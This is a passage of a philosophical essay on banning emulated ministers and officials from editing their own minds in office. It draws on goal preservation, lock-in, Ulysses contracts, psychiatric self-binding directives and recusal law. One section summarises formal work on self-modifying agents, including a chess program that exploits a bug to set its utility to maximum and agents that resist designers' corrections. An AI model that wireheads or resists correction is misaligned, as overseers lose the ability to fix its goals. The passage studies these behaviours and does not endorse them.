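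The reason to hold an emulated minister to a stricter standard than a biological one is that edits could eventually be more precise and lasting than drugs. Drinamyl affected large parts of Eden's brain at once, wore off within hours and had effects that a doctor could recognise. No pill could have removed his guilt about one decision and left everything else as it was. A skilled engineer might eventually be able to do that permanently to a mind stored as data. Early edits, though, may be much closer to drugs, with broad effects that nobody fully understands. An emulated minister who wanted only a simulated painkiller could fairly complain that the law treated her worse than Eden, and a sensible system would need a process for considering that complaint.

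### Would she protect her own values anyway?

Someone might reply that the ban is unnecessary because a person with good values would refuse to damage them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to refuse changes that would replace its goals, because those goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them.

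Writers on AI safety often illustrate this with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. After taking it he would be quite content to kill, so one might think that he has nothing to fear from it. But he has to decide before he takes the pill, while he still cares about human life, and he can see that people would die if he swallowed it. So he refuses. (A series of much smaller pills might be harder for him to resist.)

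Everitt and colleagues tested Omohundro's argument formally and found that it holds only under certain conditions. In their model of an agent that edits its goals, each action a(t) = (w(t), u(t+1)) consists of what the agent does in the world, w(t), and its choice of next utility function, u(t+1). The utility function gives every possible history a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these scores, multiplying a score k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later scores count for less.

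Whether such an agent rewrites its own goals depends on how it evaluates the change. It might judge future events by its current goals or by the goals it will have after the edit. It might also predict its future conduct from its current policy or from the policy it will actually follow after the edit.

| Kind of agent | Goals used to score the future | Policy used to predict its conduct | What it does |
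|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either | Gives itself goals that anything would satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will really have | Makes only harmless edits, and resists correction by others |

A hedonistic agent maximizes its total score by adopting a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ = 0.9, that is 10. If it had kept its old goals and expected to score 0.6 at every step, its expected total would have been 6. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to enter a command setting its utility to 1 for ever. The program then has no reason to play good chess and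 only has to make sure that nobody changes the setting back.

An ignorant agent cares about its present goals, but it predicts the future as if its present policy will continue no matter how it edits itself. Edits don't change that prediction, so the agent sees no reason to avoid them.

A realistic agent behaves like Gandhi. If its first policy is the best available by its original goals, every later policy it adopts will choose actions just as good by those goals. Suppose the agent is considering a successor policy that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, this flaw lowers the successor's expected score. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore pick a different policy, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. A realistic chess program would leave the bug alone, since it could foresee that its edited self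 would lose games.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the agent knows what its edits will do, its goals concern what happens in the world and not the edits themselves, and it chooses perfectly. The guarantee also covers only the situations that the agent's choices lead to, so an adopted policy may be terrible in circumstances that the agent has made sure will never arise.

Human beings fall short of these conditions in several ways. The minister who wants to lose her fear of conflict doesn't know what else the fear does for her. She knows she is editing herself, but her forecast leaves out many of the consequences, so in that respect she is closer to the ignorant agent.

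People also care a lot about how they will feel, which makes them partly hedonistic. A commander who wants to be rid of guilt may be thinking only that tomorrow he will look back on the attack and feel fine, and not about whether his present conscience would approve of the man he will become. Like the chess program's edit, his would improve the score by changing how it is assigned.

A person also does not have a single set of goals to preserve. At three in the morning during a crisis, a minister may be sick of a scruple that she would defend after a night's sleep. If she could edit her own mind, she could act on that mood and remove the scruple permanently, instead of only complaining about it.

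Even if she were perfectly realistic, goal preservation would protect *her* goals, which the public may not share. If she cares mainly about staying in power, she may regard her guilt as an obstacle that it would be rational to remove. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers when they try to correct a badly chosen goal. They add that if learning would gradually change the agent's goals, the agent will want to become one that doesn't learn. A minister devoted to a cause could have the same reason to make herself immune to argument. In this case goal preservation is a reason for the ban, which would forbid that edit.

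The objection has some force against fears of obviously monstrous edits. Most decent people would refuse to become murderers, as Gandhi does, and we needn't assume that every emulated minister would delete her conscience. But the objection is much less reassuring about edits that have hidden side effects or seem like relief from a burden.

### Power changes people without any edit

A different objection is that the mind the committee approved will not last four years anyway, because an emulated person's values would drift as anyone's do. Even people who hope to build safe AI from emulations expect this. One of them thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, but expects the two to drift apart unless someone takes deliberate countermeasures. The emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what she currently wanted. An emulation run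 faster than real time would drift even more during a minister's term.

Power itself may push the drift in a bad direction. In a book reviewed in *The Hubris Syndrome* (Skidelsky, 2007), David Owen argues that overconfidence leading to self-destruction is a particular kind of mental illness, which he finds in politicians, military commanders and the heads of large companies. If he is right, an officeholder could become reckless without anyone editing her stored state, and a ban on edits would not prevent it. The diagnosis is contentious. Owen himself notes in *Hubris and Nemesis in Heads of Government* (2006) that what the press and public regard as mental illness in a leader differs from what doctors are ready to diagnose.

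The advocate of emulation mentioned above argues roughly that ordinary change is acceptable because people usually approve of how their values have developed. A critic replied that such approval proves very little. The critic guessed that about 70% of it comes from our valuing what we now value, another 20% from a habit of justifying our decisions afterwards, and only about 10% from changes that our earlier selves would have agreed to. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the critic's point seems right, and it applies to edits as well, since an edited minister who says she is glad of the change has told us almost nothing about whether it was a good one.

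The case for treating edits differently has to rest on how the change happens. Ordinary drift, like therapy, is usually slow enough for other people to notice and object. If a minister grows harsher towards refugees, a parliamentary committee can also look at the meetings she attended and the reports she read, and ask what persuaded her. An edit might make her equally harsh over a weekend, and the only honest explanation would be that an engineer had altered some numbers.

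Drift is also hard to direct. A minister who chooses flattering advisers and avoids people who make her uncomfortable may well dull her conscience over time, but she can't decide to lose her guilt about one bombing by the end of the week. Editing would let her remove whichever feeling was restraining her at that moment, which is likely the one other people most need her to keep.

Self-editing differs in degree from the ordinary ways officeholders change. A leader surrounded by courtiers may change quickly without accounting for it, while an emulated official might publish every detail of an edit. The differences still seem large enough to justify a rule. A bank can similarly forbid its cashiers to rewrite the ledger, even though some will make mistakes in adding up.

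The ban can't guarantee that an officeholder's mind stays the same for the whole term, and it removes one remedy for unwanted changes. If a minister realises in her third year that office has made her arrogant, the ban stops her from having an engineer undo the change or going back to the snapshot of her first day. She would have to rely on the means biological ministers have, such as blunt friends, therapy or resignation. A government worried mainly about hubris would benefit more from short terms and a free press than from any rule about editing.

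### Moral improvement and the danger of lock-in

The ban does the most harm when an edit would make an officeholder a better person. Suppose a review of an emulated judge's sentences shows that she punishes one ethnic group more severely than others for the same crimes. She is horrified and tries to correct for the bias, but can't do so reliably. An engineer offers to remove it. Under the ban she has to refuse, and some defendants would continue to receive harsher sentences because of their ethnicity.

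On a larger scale, a society of unedited rulers could become stuck with their faults. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how that might happen. It defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Values are locked in when every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than was once possible and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

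They claim that artificial general intelligence would make such a state technologically feasible for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they say little about how likely it is. They first argue that written laws and scriptures leave out most of what their authors thought, so later generations can't learn what those authors would have said about a new problem. An institution that had stored an emulated founder could start her up and ask.

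It could also keep the file free of errors. Suppose an institution stores the same data in three places and accepts the majority version. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at any given point in the data, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%. Copies in distant places would survive a local disaster. The institution could also protect its computations by running each part several times and passing on the most common answer.

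But a perfect file doesn't guarantee constant values, since a mind may change as it runs and learns. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this and lists ways to prevent it. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the founder, which has had no chance to drift. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue, or take a majority vote to cancel out effectively random changes. It could frequently reset its staff to a well-tested state. As a last resort, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change anyone's mind, though this would end progress in philosophy. The essay presents its conclusions about drift as less certain than those about storage.

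Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, applies the argument to rulers, including an emulation of a malevolent person. It contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's leaders, who have differed in personality, health and competence even though the regime has tried to keep its ideology intact. The group expects digital rulers not to vary in this way, because they have no biological or psychological limits on their stability.

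This seems overstated for an emulated person. An emulation reproduces someone's psychology, including her moods and her capacity to change her mind. Error correction would protect her from faulty memory chips, but a persuasive book could still change her views. Emulation does remove the need for a successor, since she wouldn't have to die.

Historians don't agree on how much that matters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged. Coups, revolts and foreign armies removed many dictators before old age did. The essay argues that these dangers might also fade once loyal AI systems replaced the soldiers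 and officials a dictator depends on.

A ban on self-editing would hinder a ruler who wants to fix her values in place. It forbids the most direct methods, which are to reset herself to an old snapshot whenever she drifts, as Salamon imagined a "Big Brother" doing to others, or to edit out her openness to argument. The ban does harm where a ruler would have used editing to become better. Nobody knows how common such rulers would be, and guesses are a poor basis for policy, but people who seek power for its own sake seem more likely to want their convictions hardened than softened.

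The ban leaves ways around it. A minister could keep a copy of her younger self as an adviser without editing any mind. A compliant committee could also appoint a new copy of a ruler every four years, each made from the same snapshot taken on the ruler's first day in office. Each copy would serve one term and obey the ban, but the country would have the same ruler, with at most four years of drift, for as long as the committee liked. Term limits for emulated people would therefore have to treat all copies of a person as one candidate.

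Formation Research suggests that engineers could counter a locked-in digital ruler by adding random errors to her mind, restarting her at regular intervals so that she has to establish control again, or designing her mind to stop working after a certain time. It concedes that random errors would probably make her less capable overall. Restarting also looks doubtful. It might weaken the ruler's hold on power, but it would also restore her earlier values, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* recommends resets. A fixed term of office achieves much of what a limited lifespan would, without requiring anyone to damage a mind.

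Limiting the ban to a term of office also leaves room for moral improvement. An officeholder who wants to be more compassionate can finish her term, have the edit, live with it for a while and stand again. Voters would then be choosing the edited person and would have some record of how she behaves. While in office, she can still learn in the ordinary way, from arguments, mistakes and the people her decisions affect. This argument assumes that the emulation can learn, which most current brain models can't do.

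*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. A ban tied to short terms fits that description fairly well, because it stops officeholders from directly editing their own minds while still allowing change through elections and argument.

The ban suits the biased judge less well. If her term has three years left, waiting means three more years of unfair sentences, and if she holds her post for life, she can't edit herself unless she resigns. So a country that wanted the ban would have good reason to give its emulated judges fixed terms, and to decide in advance what they should do about a fault that must be fixed before their term ends.

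## Ulysses contracts: binding one's later self

An emulated judge who discovers a bias in herself three years before her term ends, or a minister who is tired of being afraid, may now reject the ban on editing her own mind that she accepted earlier. The natural reply is that she agreed to it. The force of that agreement depends on whether people can bind their later selves. Psychiatrists have a lot of practical experience with this problem because some of their patients ask to have their later choices restricted.

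### The parts of the contract

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him even if he begs. A Ulysses contract works the same way. Someone accepts a restriction while she trusts her own judgement. Other people enforce it once an agreed event occurs, and she can't cancel it when she most wants to.

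The psychiatric version is called a self-binding directive. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) describe it as a document in which a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment, and which she cannot revoke in the circumstances she wrote it for.

Gergel and Owen (2015) develop the idea in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* through the case of P, a man with bipolar disorder. When manic, he has endless energy and loses his inhibitions and doubts. He has been in hospital about twenty times, and during one episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. Early in an episode he still seems to be in control, so doctors usually can't compel him to accept treatment, and by the time they can, he has already done the damage. When he is well, he asks them to step in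 sooner, although he hates compulsory treatment. His warning signs include fast speech, irritability and talking about philosophical questions.

Under their proposal, P and his clinician would write the directive while he was well. If the signs listed in it appeared, the clinical team would offer him the treatment he had agreed to. If he refused, assessors would immediately test whether he still had *capacity*, the ability to make his own decision about treatment, using his list of signs as evidence. They could detain and treat him only if he had lost capacity. He could revoke or rewrite the directive at any time while he had capacity.

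The ban on self-editing has the same parts, but some of them differ a good deal.

| | Ulysses | P's directive | The minister's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the restriction | Ulysses, before he hears the song | P, while he is well | The minister, on her appointment |
| Who enforces it | His crew | Clinicians, under a tribunal or court | Courts and the operators of her hardware |
| What brings it into force | The voyage past the Sirens | Loss of capacity | Taking office |
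| What it does | Holds him in place | Allows others to detain and treat him | Stops engineers from making an edit she wants |
| When it ends | When the ship is out of earshot | When he recovers, or revokes it while he has capacity | When she leaves office |

The ban is gentler than P's directive in one way, since nobody would lock the minister up or force anything into her mind. It looks more like an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about "self-command" in the 1980s, in which a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she pleads for it. He keeps his word simply by not giving it. But the ban is also stricter than P's directive, because the minister can't revoke it however clearly she is thinking.

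According to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, people in Germany can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal even after committing them to hospital. This is similar to the minister telling engineers never to edit her mind. But a German patient can cancel her refusal without any formalities, and Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because she would only be consenting to care. The ban is supposed to stop the minister from later consenting to an edit.

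### Why the earlier self should win

Schelling noticed that the law does little to help people who want to bind themselves. An ordinary promise has a second party, who can insist on it or release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to herself is both parties, so she can release herself at any time. People who are serious about binding themselves therefore involve others. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could deposit a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would mail if a later test found cocaine. A doctor, for example, might address his letter to his licensing board.

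The scheme works because the doctor can't get his letter back, but that doesn't prove his earlier self was right. The woman in labour knows more about the pain than she did when she gave her instructions. Schelling offered no general rule for deciding which self other people should obey.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known defense of the earlier self. In its example, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to let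 him revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably feel unable to, because she made her promise to the young man and only the young man could release her from it.

The older nobleman isn't ill, which makes him a closer match for the minister than P is. But he has already changed, whereas the minister may have the same values as on the day of her appointment and want an edit that would make her different. If her case involves a new self, it is the person who would exist after the edit. Parfit's reasoning therefore gives us more reason to be careful about letting an edited minister approve her own edit than to overrule the unedited minister, as the ban would.

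Some defenders of Ulysses contracts say instead that the earlier decision expresses a person's authentic self. In Gergel and Owen's careful version of this argument, P's usual values are those that recur throughout his life, and mania interrupts them. Three Swedish ethicists and clinicians, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, object in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020) that we rarely know which of two conflicting desires is authentic. People do change their minds, and an impulsive or destructive wish may still be someone's own. The three suspect that talk of authenticity often disguises a judgement about what would be good for the person.

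Authenticity might even be a reason to allow the edit. The minister may have hated her fear of conflict since childhood, and forgotten about it only on the day she accepted the ban, when she was feeling optimistic.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. He largely withdrew this view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because the people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, such as rival parties and later generations.

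This seems true of the ban as well. Legislators would write it, the public would benefit from it, and the minister would accept it as a condition of the job. That removes Schelling's difficulty, because she would be making her promise to someone else and couldn't release herself from it. Likewise, the nobleman's wife could refuse him simply because the peasants need the land, without deciding whether he is still the man she married. But a rule that mainly protects other people has to be justified by reference to them, and the minister's consent can't replace that justification.

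### What patients think about self-binding

The psychiatric evidence is still useful, partly because it comes from people who have actually faced the choice. The largest study, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), analysed an online survey from autumn 2017 that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether it is a good idea for a person to ask others to follow her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said yes, 120 were undecided and 90 said no.

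Gergel and colleagues then studied the written reasons that 565 of these people gave. Most (463, or 82%) supported self-binding, and 411 of them explained that their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner or avoiding suicide. One supporter already used such a statement to let staff detain her if necessary, and felt it gave her power back.

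Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, about half (33) had practical worries, for instance that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Twenty-six argued that their thinking during an episode is still valid. One objector enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Twenty-six thought that overruling them would be disrespectful or would violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. A few instead trusted doctors to decide at the time and didn't want an earlier guess to get in the way.

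The 77% is not a reliable estimate of what people with bipolar disorder want in general. Only 5.61% of those on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers, and people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to respond. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and many had degrees. The question also began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The survey still shows that many people with direct experience of severe illness want this option. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained in hospital at least once, compared with 25% of opponents, so the supporters were not simply unaware of what compulsion is like.

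Very little of this support carries over to the minister. The main reason patients gave was that illness distorts their thinking, and she isn't ill. Patients also knew from experience how they think when ill and when well. P, for example, has become manic and recovered many times. No one has ever had their mind directly edited, so a minister who accepts the ban on her first day is guessing what she will want later and what an edit would do to her.

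### Dutch law in practice

The Netherlands, one of the few countries that give self-binding directives a specific legal form, introduced them in 2008 and changed the rules in 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that a patient must be at least 16 and that an independent physician must confirm she has capacity. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her. It must specify when compulsory treatment should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last. Gloeckler and colleagues add that she must name a contact person and state how long the directive is valid. To change or revoke it, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it.

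Before a directive can be enforced, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the usual route to authorisation. A public prosecutor starts preparing a petition and appoints a medical director, who appoints a psychiatrist to examine the patient and a care manager to draft a treatment plan. The prosecutor then takes the petition to a civil judge. Critics have called the law a "bureaucratic monster". Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation based on a directive can take more than four weeks, although a patient may become severely ill within days.

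Few people use the procedure. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with directives and one policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought directives gave patients more control over their care. Some said a directive could even prevent compulsion by reminding a patient of what she had wanted when well and persuading her to accept help.

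They also described failures. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward about it. Another patient's sister warned that a relapse was starting. The clinicians, who had seen the patient the day before, disagreed, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. In a third case everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment was urgent, but the authorisation due within three days didn't arrive in time.

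The interviewees rarely raised ethicists' worries about directives, such as what happens when someone sincerely changes her mind. This is only weak evidence that the worries are misplaced, because the study included only patients who had chosen to have a directive, and three of the seven worked in mental health institutions.

Still, the failures have lessons for the ban. An engineer might edit a minister overnight, so a rule that depended on someone noticing warning signs and going to court would take effect too late. If the minister ran at five times human speed, a four-week procedure would last twenty weeks for her. The engineers would therefore have to refuse every edit until they saw a valid permission.

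The ban does have a clearer trigger than some psychiatric directives. Gergel and Owen criticise a directive under the earlier Dutch law that allowed doctors to detain a woman for six weeks if she showed any two of eight signs. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, which healthy people also do. A request for a direct edit is much harder to mistake for something else.

### A competent person who has changed her mind

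The analogy's greatest weakness is that the minister may be fully competent when she asks for the edit. Mania usually impairs people's ability to decide about treatment, and Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted with mania had impaired capacity. Lundahl and colleagues consider what happens to the case for self-binding when the person's capacity isn't impaired.

Borderline personality disorder involves intense, rapidly changing emotions and impulses towards self-harm. In Stockholm, some patients with this diagnosis come to an emergency unit and agree to admission only if the doctors make it compulsory, because they fear they will otherwise leave and act on a suicidal impulse. In effect they are asking for a Ulysses contract, although Swedish mental health law doesn't provide for one. Unlike most people in a manic episode, these patients can usually understand their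 situation and make decisions about treatment even during a crisis.

Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care when a patient lacks capacity and the care will benefit her, but they doubt that either condition holds for this group. If a patient asks to leave the next day, her earlier request doesn't make her less competent, so doctors who hold her are overriding a capable adult. The benefit is also unclear. They found no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide, and British guidelines warn that taking responsibility from them may weaken their ability to look after themselves. Lundahl and colleagues allow that a contract may be justified for conditions such as mania.

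A doctor would have no reason to doubt the minister's capacity either. She can explain how her fear of conflict harms her work and list the risks of removing it. The few possible arguments that she isn't competent look weak.

One argument for overriding the minister's later wish to edit her mind is that her brain makes her want the edit, so the wish isn't free. Lundahl and colleagues reject the equivalent claim about psychiatric patients because it would apply just as well to everyone else. The argument is unusually tempting with an emulation, because engineers could watch the program compute the wish step by step, but it would also apply to the minister's acceptance of the ban, which the same program computed.

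Power may have distorted the officeholder's judgement. If it has distorted it so badly that she can't decide about her own mind, she shouldn't be deciding about wars and budgets either. Her colleagues should then remove her from office, which is a much stronger measure than refusing her an edit.

A third possibility is that she is in a passing mood, as competent people often are. Some self-binding would help, but a delay of a few weeks, with a requirement to repeat the request at the end, would deal with most such moods. The risk of a passing mood therefore wouldn't justify making her wait three years.

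A Ulysses contract alone can't justify the ban when a competent minister has thought about her request, because her earlier agreement isn't enough to overrule her present judgement for her own good. The ban may still be justified, because Lundahl and colleagues argue against detention, physical restraint and forced medication, which are much harsher than withholding an edit. Their test also concerns whether compulsion benefits the patient, whereas the ban exists mainly to benefit everyone else.

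### Whether the public's interest fills the gap

Under Dutch law, according to Nauta and Meynen, clinicians must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. A minister or a commander can endanger far more people than almost any patient. If other people's safety can justify treating someone against her will, it can presumably justify refusing to operate on her mind.

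A Dutch judge, however, can authorise compulsory care only after finding that the particular patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and that the treatment is likely to work, proportionate to the risk, and a last resort. The ban would apply to every emulated officeholder without anyone showing that she was dangerous. The minister could fairly object that the law treats her worse than a patient, because a patient gets a hearing.

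The best answer is that nobody could hold a useful hearing yet. A psychiatrist can predict roughly what happens when mania goes untreated, because thousands of people have been through it, but a panel would have no such experience with edits to emulated minds. A general rule is reasonable when no one can assess the cases individually and a mistake could affect a whole country.

Whether the ban is proportionate depends on the office. A defence minister who edited her own mind could do very great harm, and the ban would delay her edit by a few years at most. The same delay would be hard to defend for a clerk who issues parking permits. The burden on any officeholder is heavier if the edit would treat an illness, and such edits would need a separate permission system.

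The public's interest therefore provides most of the justification that the Ulysses argument lacks, at least for powerful offices. It doesn't settle whether the burden is fair to the minister, and her agreement is relevant to that question. Conflict of interest is a separate reason for the ban, since an officeholder who judges her own fitness for an edit is judging her own case.

### The right to change one's own mind

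Anders Sandberg, who later helped to set out how engineers might emulate a brain, defended "morphological freedom" in a 2001 essay. He argued that the right to one's own body includes a right to modify it as one wishes and a right not to have others modify it. He saw this as a negative right, meaning that other people must not interfere but needn't help or pay. Writers on "cognitive liberty" make a similar claim about the mind. They hold that a competent adult should be free to decide what happens in her own head, and that the state needs a very good reason to stop her.

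Both arguments are especially strong for an emulated person because her body and mind are parts of the same program. The ban would control what she may do with nearly all of herself. Someone who became an emulation partly to improve herself might see the ban as a serious loss.

The usual reply is that she can choose between editing her mind and holding office. She has a right to edit her own mind, but no right to command an army on whatever terms she likes. The ban applies only if she takes office, and if she comes to find it unbearable, she can resign and arrange an edit the same day. People already give up important freedoms to hold public posts. In many countries, a serving judge may not campaign for a political party, although any other citizen may.

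This reply seems convincing to me for a minister who sought the job, understood the ban and can leave. It also explains why her agreement on the first day matters, which is that it shows she took on the burden by choice, though not that her earlier self knew best. The ban may even protect her freedom. If her party wanted to make her more ruthless, she could point to the law and refuse without accusing anyone.

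Resigning can harm other people. A minister who resigns in the middle of a negotiation may do more damage than her fear of conflict did, and a commander can hardly walk away during a battle. A short notice period would be reasonable, as it is in most jobs, but one as long as the term would cancel the right to resign.

### When she cannot refuse or leave

An emulated person needs hardware to go on living, a dependence with no real parallel for a biological official. At the prices estimated for the first emulations, hardly anyone could afford her own. If the state paid for the minister's computers only while she was in office, she would have to choose between keeping her fear and resigning to be switched off, which few people would call a free choice. A government that relied on her right to resign would have to guarantee her running time afterwards, on machines that her former colleagues couldn't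 shut down.

Copying creates a different problem if an officeholder resigns and the operators fill the vacancy by starting the snapshot from her first day in office. The copy remembers accepting the ban a moment ago, so her agreement looks recent. But she accepted it expecting to be able to resign, and the state has just shown that it can respond to a resignation by starting another copy of her. The copy will probably want the same edit as the original within months. Each copy would need her own right to refuse the post and to leave it, or else the original's resignation would pass the burden to someone almost identical.

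A harder case is an emulated person whose makers have shaped what she wants. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its engineers test her values in staged situations. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. Eventually she deeply holds the values they want and experiences them as her own. The engineers also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on those values. Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that making such minds safe could easily involve wronging them.

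If Emma took office and accepted a ban on self-editing, her consent would mainly reflect how her engineers had built her. A right to resign wouldn't help her much, because they could have removed any wish to use it. The ban would also restrict the wrong person. Emma is unlikely to edit herself, but her makers have edited her many times, and a law that let them continue would protect neither her nor the public.

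The argument from voluntary office therefore fails for anyone in Emma's position, and for an emulated person whose owner or government won't let her leave. There is still reason to forbid such a person from editing herself while in office, since an edited commander is just as dangerous to everyone else whether or not she volunteered. But the ban would protect the public by placing a burden on someone who never accepted it and can't escape it. It would be better to release her from the post first and let her decide about the edit afterwards.

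It would be better still not to appoint her. Before giving an emulated person power, a state could require evidence that she was able to turn it down. An independent interviewer could speak to her on hardware that her employer doesn't control, and promise that she would keep running whether or not she accepted. For someone like Emma this wouldn't be enough. The interviewer would also need to see the full record of what her makers had changed.

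## Recusal and the forms the rule could take

A minister who took office freely has less reason to complain about the ban, but her consent doesn't explain why she shouldn't decide about the edit herself. A conflict of interest might explain it. When she asks whether she would govern better without her fear, she is assessing her own fitness for a job she holds and probably wants to keep, and courts have long been wary of that kind of judgement.

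### No one should judge her own cause

*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) traces the maxim that no one should be judge in his own cause to the Roman emperor Justinian's code. In 1610 an English court applied it to a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed practice, holding that the college could not be both judge and party. Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the maxim. People presumably act for their own benefit, so someone with a stake in a dispute is likely to decide it badly. And even a perfectly fair person shouldn't decide her own dispute, because the other side would have an equal claim to decide it.

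Judges follow the maxim mainly through recusal, withdrawing from a case in which they have a disqualifying interest or bias. Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lists specific grounds for American federal judges. A judge must withdraw if she is biased for or against a party, has personal knowledge of disputed facts, or once worked on the matter as a lawyer. She must also withdraw if a close relative is a party or if she has a financial interest in one, "however small".

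The section also sets a general standard, under which a judge must withdraw whenever her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". This tests appearances, so an unbiased judge can fail it. If the general standard is the only ground for withdrawal, the parties may agree to let the judge stay once she has fully disclosed the problem on the record. They can't waive the listed grounds.

Judges are usually the first to decide whether they should withdraw from a case. Vermeule points out that federal judges rule on motions asking them to step aside for bias, and that nobody can review such a ruling by a Supreme Court justice.

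### Caperton v. Massey

A case from West Virginia shows what can go wrong. In 2002 a jury found that the coal company A. T. Massey had defrauded Hugh Caperton and his companies, and awarded them $50 million. Massey planned to appeal to the state's highest court, where one justice was up for re-election in 2004. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, backed the challenger, a lawyer named Brent Benjamin.

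According to the opinions in Justia's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), Blankenship gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign and almost $2.5 million to a group that opposed the sitting justice, and spent just over $500,000 on his own advertising and letters. The total of about $3 million was three times what Benjamin's campaign committee spent and more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

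Caperton asked Benjamin to withdraw from the appeal. Benjamin refused, saying he had found no objective evidence of bias, and voted with the majority when the court overturned the verdict by three votes to two. Caperton then asked for a rehearing. Two other justices stepped aside, one because photographs had surfaced of him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other because he had publicly criticised Blankenship. Benjamin again refused to withdraw. As acting chief justice he chose the two replacements, refused a third request to withdraw, and voted with the majority when the court again overturned the verdict, three to two.

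In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted Benjamin's account of his own motives but asked whether the situation would tempt an average judge. That test came from a 1927 case about a village mayor who tried people for alcohol offences and received extra pay only when he convicted them. The Court said then that some mayors would surely not let $12 a case affect their judgement, but it disqualified the mayor anyway. Kennedy's practical reason for such a test was that judges examine their motives in private and may misread them.

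Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that "probability of bias" had no clear limits. He listed forty questions courts would now face, including how much money is too much, how long the bias lasts, whether a close friendship counts, and whether people who lost earlier cases can reopen them. He recalled that in 1989 the Court had created a rule against excessive civil penalties for "the rare case", then abandoned it eight years later after many new claims. Kennedy answered that the facts in West Virginia were extreme, that the Court's earlier recusal rulings had not caused a flood of claims, and that stricter state codes would settle most disputes.

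### Where the analogy helps and where it fails

Kennedy compared Blankenship to a man who chooses the judge in his own cause. The comparison fits a self-editing minister even better. Blankenship had to persuade voters, and he could not change how Benjamin thought. The minister would decide what kind of mind holds her office, and neither the voters nor the committee that approved her would have any say.

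*Caperton* also weakens the objection that the ban restricts officeholders whom no one has shown to be dangerous. The law disqualified the village mayor without requiring proof that he was corrupt. Like Benjamin, the minister may misread her own motives, so her sincerity matters as little as his did.

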